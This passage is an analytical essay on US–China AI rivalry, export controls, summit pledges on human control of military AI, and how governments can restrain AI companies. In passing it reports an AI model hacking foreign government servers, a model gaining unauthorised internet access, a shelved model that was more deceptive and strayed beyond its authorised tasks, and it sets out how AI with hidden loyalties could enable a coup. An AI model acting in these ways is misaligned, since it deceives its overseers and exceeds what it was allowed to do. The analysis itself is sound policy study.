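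Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and assurance instead. Each side would limit what it did and give the other reason to believe that holding back would not leave it helpless. Neither would need to prove its resolve by attacking, but each would still have to verify what the other was doing. A lasting MAIM arrangement would also need verification, as Delaney points out, because either side might otherwise try to finish a secret project. The threat of sabotage might push a reluctant government to negotiate, but it would also give that government a reason to hide its data centres from inspectors.

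In 2026, Frelinger and Mueller proposed "AGI Rideout", a strategy of withstanding a rival's breakthrough instead of preventing it. The name comes from nuclear strategy, where a force that can ride out an attack can absorb the first strike and still retaliate. For a nuclear power, the obvious preparations would be those that protect its ability to retaliate, such as decoys and isolated command links.

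A state that felt confident of surviving would not need to find a red line or guess what was happening in a foreign laboratory, and it would have less reason to attack in a panic. These preparations would also be useful if the rival's AI proved disappointing. They would fail against a decisive advantage, and they offer no protection against an AI that its own makers cannot control. A government that feared loss of control most would still want to stop the project, by agreement if it could.

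## How governments and AI companies behave now

There is no public evidence that any government has attacked or sabotaged a rival's AI project to stop it from becoming dominant. The United States and China have fought over AI mainly by withholding supplies from each other, while continuing to bargain. One early sign that AI had begun to free either country from the usual restraints would be that its government no longer cared how the other responded.

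### Chips, metals and a truce

In October 2022 the United States began requiring companies to get a licence before selling China the most advanced AI chips or the machines for making them. It has tightened these controls several times since. When it widened them on 2 December 2024, China had no better chips to withhold in return, so the next day it banned sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals that manufacturers use in chips and weapons.

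A more serious exchange began the following autumn.

| Date | Move |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | The United States extends its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted one, which brings in thousands of Chinese subsidiaries |
| 9 October 2025 | China requires licences for five more rare earths, and for many goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths account for as little as 0.1 per cent of their value |
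| 10 October 2025 | President Trump threatens an extra 100 per cent tariff and controls on critical software from 1 November |
| 30 October 2025 | Trump and Xi Jinping meet in South Korea. China agrees to suspend its October controls for a year. The United States agrees to suspend its ownership rule for a year and cut one tariff from 20 to 10 per cent |
| September 2026 | The two governments extend the truce, due to expire in November, by two months |
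| 16 October 2026 | China publishes draft export controls on 23 AI technologies |
| 16 November 2026 | The United States further restricts China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad |

In October 2025, China issued a rule claiming the right to license foreign goods containing its rare earths, much as the United States already did for some chips made in other countries with American technology. China said it would decide case by case whether to allow exports of the metals for the most advanced chips and for AI with military uses. Because China dominates rare-earth refining, the rule could have hampered the chip factories on which American AI companies depend.

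The two governments' behavior resembled tit-for-tat. Each responded quickly and in kind, and each relented when the other did. Within three weeks of announcing its controls, China had agreed to suspend them in return for the United States suspending its ownership rule. The United States had the better AI models throughout, but it did not have a decisive strategic advantage, since its need for the metals forced it to suspend a rule it wanted.

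However, fear of retaliation stopped the two sides from going further only after the first moves had been made, and most of the chip controls stayed in place. Trump did agree in December 2025 to let the American company Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not Nvidia's best. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the H200 is still the most advanced chip China can buy, and that Chinese companies have ordered few of them as they try to build their own.

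Both sides have kept some of their promises. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) cites Bessent as saying that China was buying the 25 million tons of soybeans it had promised but was behind on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods. American officials also complained that too few rare earths were arriving. In theory, when a truce has a fixed end date, both sides have more reason to cheat as it approaches. This truce may have lasted partly because the two leaders kept arranging to meet again: in Beijing in May 2026, Washington in September, Shenzhen in November and, if the plan holds, Miami in December.

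China's draft export controls of October 2026 cover technologies for AI models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) explains that they would apply to a Chinese company that deployed a restricted model abroad, but not to one that let foreigners use it through a website or app. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) adds that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

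China's draft restrictions on AI exports make more sense as protection than as retaliation. Beijing now seems to regard some of its AI as too valuable to share, much as Washington did with chips in 2022. The restrictions would be weak retaliation because American AI companies need Chinese metals far more than Chinese algorithms, and China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

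The American restrictions of 16 November followed a scandal at Nvidia, so they may not have been a reply to China's draft. They came three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet, and Xi still went ahead with the meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two held hands and hugged briefly, though the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unsettled.

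Trade and tit-for-tat therefore still restrain both countries, but both are trying to depend less on each other. China's share of American goods trade fell from about 16 per cent in 2017 to roughly 7 per cent in 2025, according to US Census Bureau figures. That is still far more than the Soviet Union's share during the Cold War. Tariffs and fear of dependence explain the fall much better than AI does. Bessent says that the United States does not want to break off economic relations and needs only to "de-risk". Copeland argues that the trade states expect in future restrains them more than the trade they have now. If he is right, these efforts to reduce dependence matter more than this year's soybean purchases.

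### Two accounts of the same summits

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a US–China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The dialogue's official name is the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. The name is therefore not evidence that either government expects machines far more capable than people.

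China gave a similar account of this meeting. In its official summary, Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed the incident channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

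A week later Trump seemed to change direction. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he dismissed such cooperation and announced a voluntary accord among the leaders of six large American technology companies. On 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) again reported that the two leaders disagreed.

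The next day Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed to develop joint guardrails for AI, according to *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. The same day, Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

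Neither agreement appears in China's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua. In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely on AI's security risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control. Trump proposes cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The only new agreement Xinhua reports is to draw up an action plan for what it calls strategic stability.

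Xi's words are compatible with what Trump and Bessent said, so the omission does not prove them wrong. But "should" is weaker than "agreed", and a government can more easily abandon a promise it has not announced to its own people. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work.

In Patell and Guest's terms, these promises are poor signals. A government gives up almost nothing by pledging to keep a human involved, so an aggressive government would pledge it as readily as a restrained one, and nobody has proposed a way to verify such pledges. Trump's changes of position within eight weeks also give Beijing little reason to treat any one statement as settled policy.

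The incident channel could be more useful, because it might help even governments that distrust each other. While Xi was in Washington, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), an opinion article by Cory Alpert, argues that this raised the prospect of hostile acts with no political decision behind them. If the servers had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether the American government was responsible. An early call through the channel might have helped them decide, if they believed it.

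Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) says that the three leaders reached agreements in November on nuclear risks as well as energy.

### The ship that nobody boarded

A week before Xi's visit, CNN reported that an AI error had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises the story for a shipping news site.

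In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format apparently made it look reliable.

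The report circulated within the military, which began preparing to intercept the ship. Aircraft took off and armed personnel got ready to board. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the mistake and called off the operation.

This account depends on four anonymous sources who all spoke to CNN, and only two of them mentioned the armed personnel. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, had not immediately responded either. Other outlets mostly repeated CNN's report, so they add little evidence.

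One of the four sources said the episode "almost started a war", which is probably too strong. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks until inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. China was furious, but no fighting followed. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, especially if someone had resisted. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, goes much further and treats the episode as something that could have led to human extinction, but that would have required a long series of further bad decisions.

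The principle that Bessent described would not have prevented the mistake, because people were involved at every stage. An analyst asked the question, circulated the answer and made it look official. A comparison with the original intelligence stopped the operation, and the same kind of check helped American officers dismiss the false missile warning of June 1980. According to CNN, the American military has no single standard for verifying information that AI produces. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force that turns intelligence into action faster, which could leave less time for such checks.

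The incident provides little evidence about whether AI makes states bolder. Nobody thought the United States could safely ignore China's response. Officials thought they were intercepting nuclear weapons parts, and fear of retaliation restrains a government less when it believes it has an excellent reason to act.

### Who can stop an AI company?

Unlike great powers, AI companies have governments above them. Several groups can restrain a company without using force. Courts can fine it or block its plans, and regulators can keep its products off the market. Customers can switch to a rival, investors can withhold money, and employees can resign or tell the press what they know. Rivals can copy a successful product within months.

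These pressures do not always favour caution. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which was supposed to put the company's mission ahead of profit, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned as chief executive within five days.

Individual resignations carry less weight. Fortune (2026) reports that a senior robotics engineer left OpenAI in March 2026 over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. That September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His resignation caused a public outcry. But a large company can manage without one engineer or researcher, and it will need human staff less as AI does more of the work. The threat to resign could therefore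 weaken, much as a trade boycott has less effect on a self-sufficient state.

Even a company that no longer needed customers, investors or staff would still operate inside a state, which could arrest its executives, occupy its data centres and cut off its power. To have a decisive advantage, the company would have to be able to defeat or take over that state. An American company would face the best-funded armed forces in the world and, unlike a rival state, would start with no army, territory or nuclear weapons.

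Taking over the state from within might be easier than defeating it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine this possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A coup today needs many soldiers and officials to take part or at least stand aside, and any of them can refuse. Advanced AI could do their work instead. The three describe how this might happen:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey that one person, even when the orders are illegal.
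- The leaders of an AI project could train a system to serve them secretly while it appeared to serve the government. If that system helped to build its successors, it could pass on the hidden loyalty.
- A few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or break into military computers.

Coup plotters might not need to control a whole army, because some past coups succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the armed forces did nothing. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that outsiders test them for hidden loyalties, and that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers.

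The argument depends on governments handing real power to AI systems they do not fully understand. Officials could keep people in the most important posts, and a rival company's AI might help expose a system's hidden loyalty. But a government that fears falling behind another country has a reason to skip those precautions. A successful coup would also worry foreign rivals, because the new rulers would have removed the parliament, courts and reluctant officers that can restrain a state even when foreigners can no longer punish it.

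### The Pentagon against Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 showed how much power a government has over an AI company and how much it can come to depend on one. Anthropic wanted guarantees that the American military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The company would not drop these limits, so the Pentagon cancelled its contract and turned to OpenAI, according to *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026). The government also banned Anthropic's technology from all its agencies, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

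The military could not stop using Claude at once. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cites two sources who said that American forces had used it in the attack on Iran despite the ban, and were still using it. The Pentagon allowed six months to remove Claude. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* cites an internal memo suggesting that Anthropic's systems were used in work on nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare.

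Anthropic went to court, with mixed results. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

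The court's reasoning resembles the fear of hidden loyalties, though the case concerned limits that Anthropic had stated openly. According to Fortune, Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, said he wanted all the AI companies on the same terms "because I need redundancy". Michael wanted to keep any one company from becoming indispensable, while Davidson and colleagues want several suppliers because that would make a coup harder. Buying from several companies could serve both purposes.

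The case can be read in opposite ways for coup risk. If a company can decide what an army's AI will do, its executives hold a power that nobody elected them to hold. But refusals built into AI will not restrain a government for long if it can remove any supplier that insists on limits. Anthropic had one of the most capable AI systems in the world, yet it responded to losing a contract by hiring lawyers, which leaves little doubt that the government is stronger.

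### Slowing down, and a lawsuit about it

AI companies face a version of the arms race between states. Each may want to slow down but fear that the others will not. Unlike states, companies are subject to a government that could make them all slow down together. The American government has not done so, and its competition laws make it risky for companies to agree among themselves to slow down.

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, he says, those projects would overtake them and could "militarily dominate democracies". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises the essay.

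Under this rule, a six-month lead allows a total delay of six months. Once the lead is gone, neither side can slow down again unless both agree to. The rule also gives American companies a reason to want a bigger lead, since it would allow more time for safety work. Bauschard replies that an overwhelming American lead might lead China to think its chance to act is running out, which is the motive for preventive war. He also asks how the lead should be measured, since one country might have the best model while the other puts AI into more factories, vehicles and hospitals.

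Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver of antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, Associated Press, 2026).

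Similar public statements do not prove an agreement, and the companies kept releasing models throughout the autumn. Still, the suit shows a real difficulty, because antitrust law exists to stop companies from jointly giving customers less, and an agreed slowdown would do that whatever its purpose. *AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, 2026) found that most of the antitrust experts it surveyed opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

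OpenAI did briefly slow down alone. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because one of them had gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains such models without live internet access.

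The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a system behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

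These decisions suggest that some restraint is possible despite competition. OpenAI gave up a planned release while its rivals were still launching models. But the September pause lasted 11 days, and the replacement for the shelved model arrived within weeks. The company has not shown that it would accept a delay long enough to lose its place among the leaders. It also had commercial reasons for caution, since a deceptive model could drive away customers and bring lawsuits or new regulation. Those reasons would be weaker for a company that expected its next model to put it permanently ahead.

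### How long leads last

First place among published AI models changes hands quickly. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one index. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October, when it was available only to selected users, and scored nine points higher than its predecessor. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. By 17 November, less than three weeks after Google took the lead, Fable 5.2 was first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

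The gap between countries is wider. The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are Chinese, so the gap between them and the best American models roughly indicates how far behind China is. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that on 3 December China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found a larger gap but covered only cybersecurity.

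| Comparison | Estimated lead | Share of a two-year weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon's time in first place | Less than 3 weeks | Less than 3% |
| Best public closed models over the best Chinese open-weight model | About 3 months | About 13% |
| Best models over open-weight models in cybersecurity | 6–7 months | 25–29% |

The last column uses the shortest time Pimpale thinks a leader would need to build what a disarming strike requires. On any of these estimates, a rival would have well over a year to work on countermeasures with AI as good as the leader's was when it started building.

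No state or company has a decisive advantage today. Russia and China can still retaliate with nuclear weapons, the United States is pressing China for rare earths, and Anthropic is asking judges to overturn a Pentagon decision. An advantage in computing power might last longer than one in software. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, though the number depends on what counts as a data centre. Benchmarks may also make followers look closer to the leader than they are, because followers can tune their models to the same tests or train them on a leader's answers.

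The gap between public models can understate a country's lead, because companies use their best systems internally before releasing them. Suppose American companies wait five months before releasing a model and Chinese companies wait two. If the best public Chinese model is three months behind the best public American one, the best internal models are six months apart. If the American companies instead waited a year, the same three-month public gap would mean an internal gap of 13 months.
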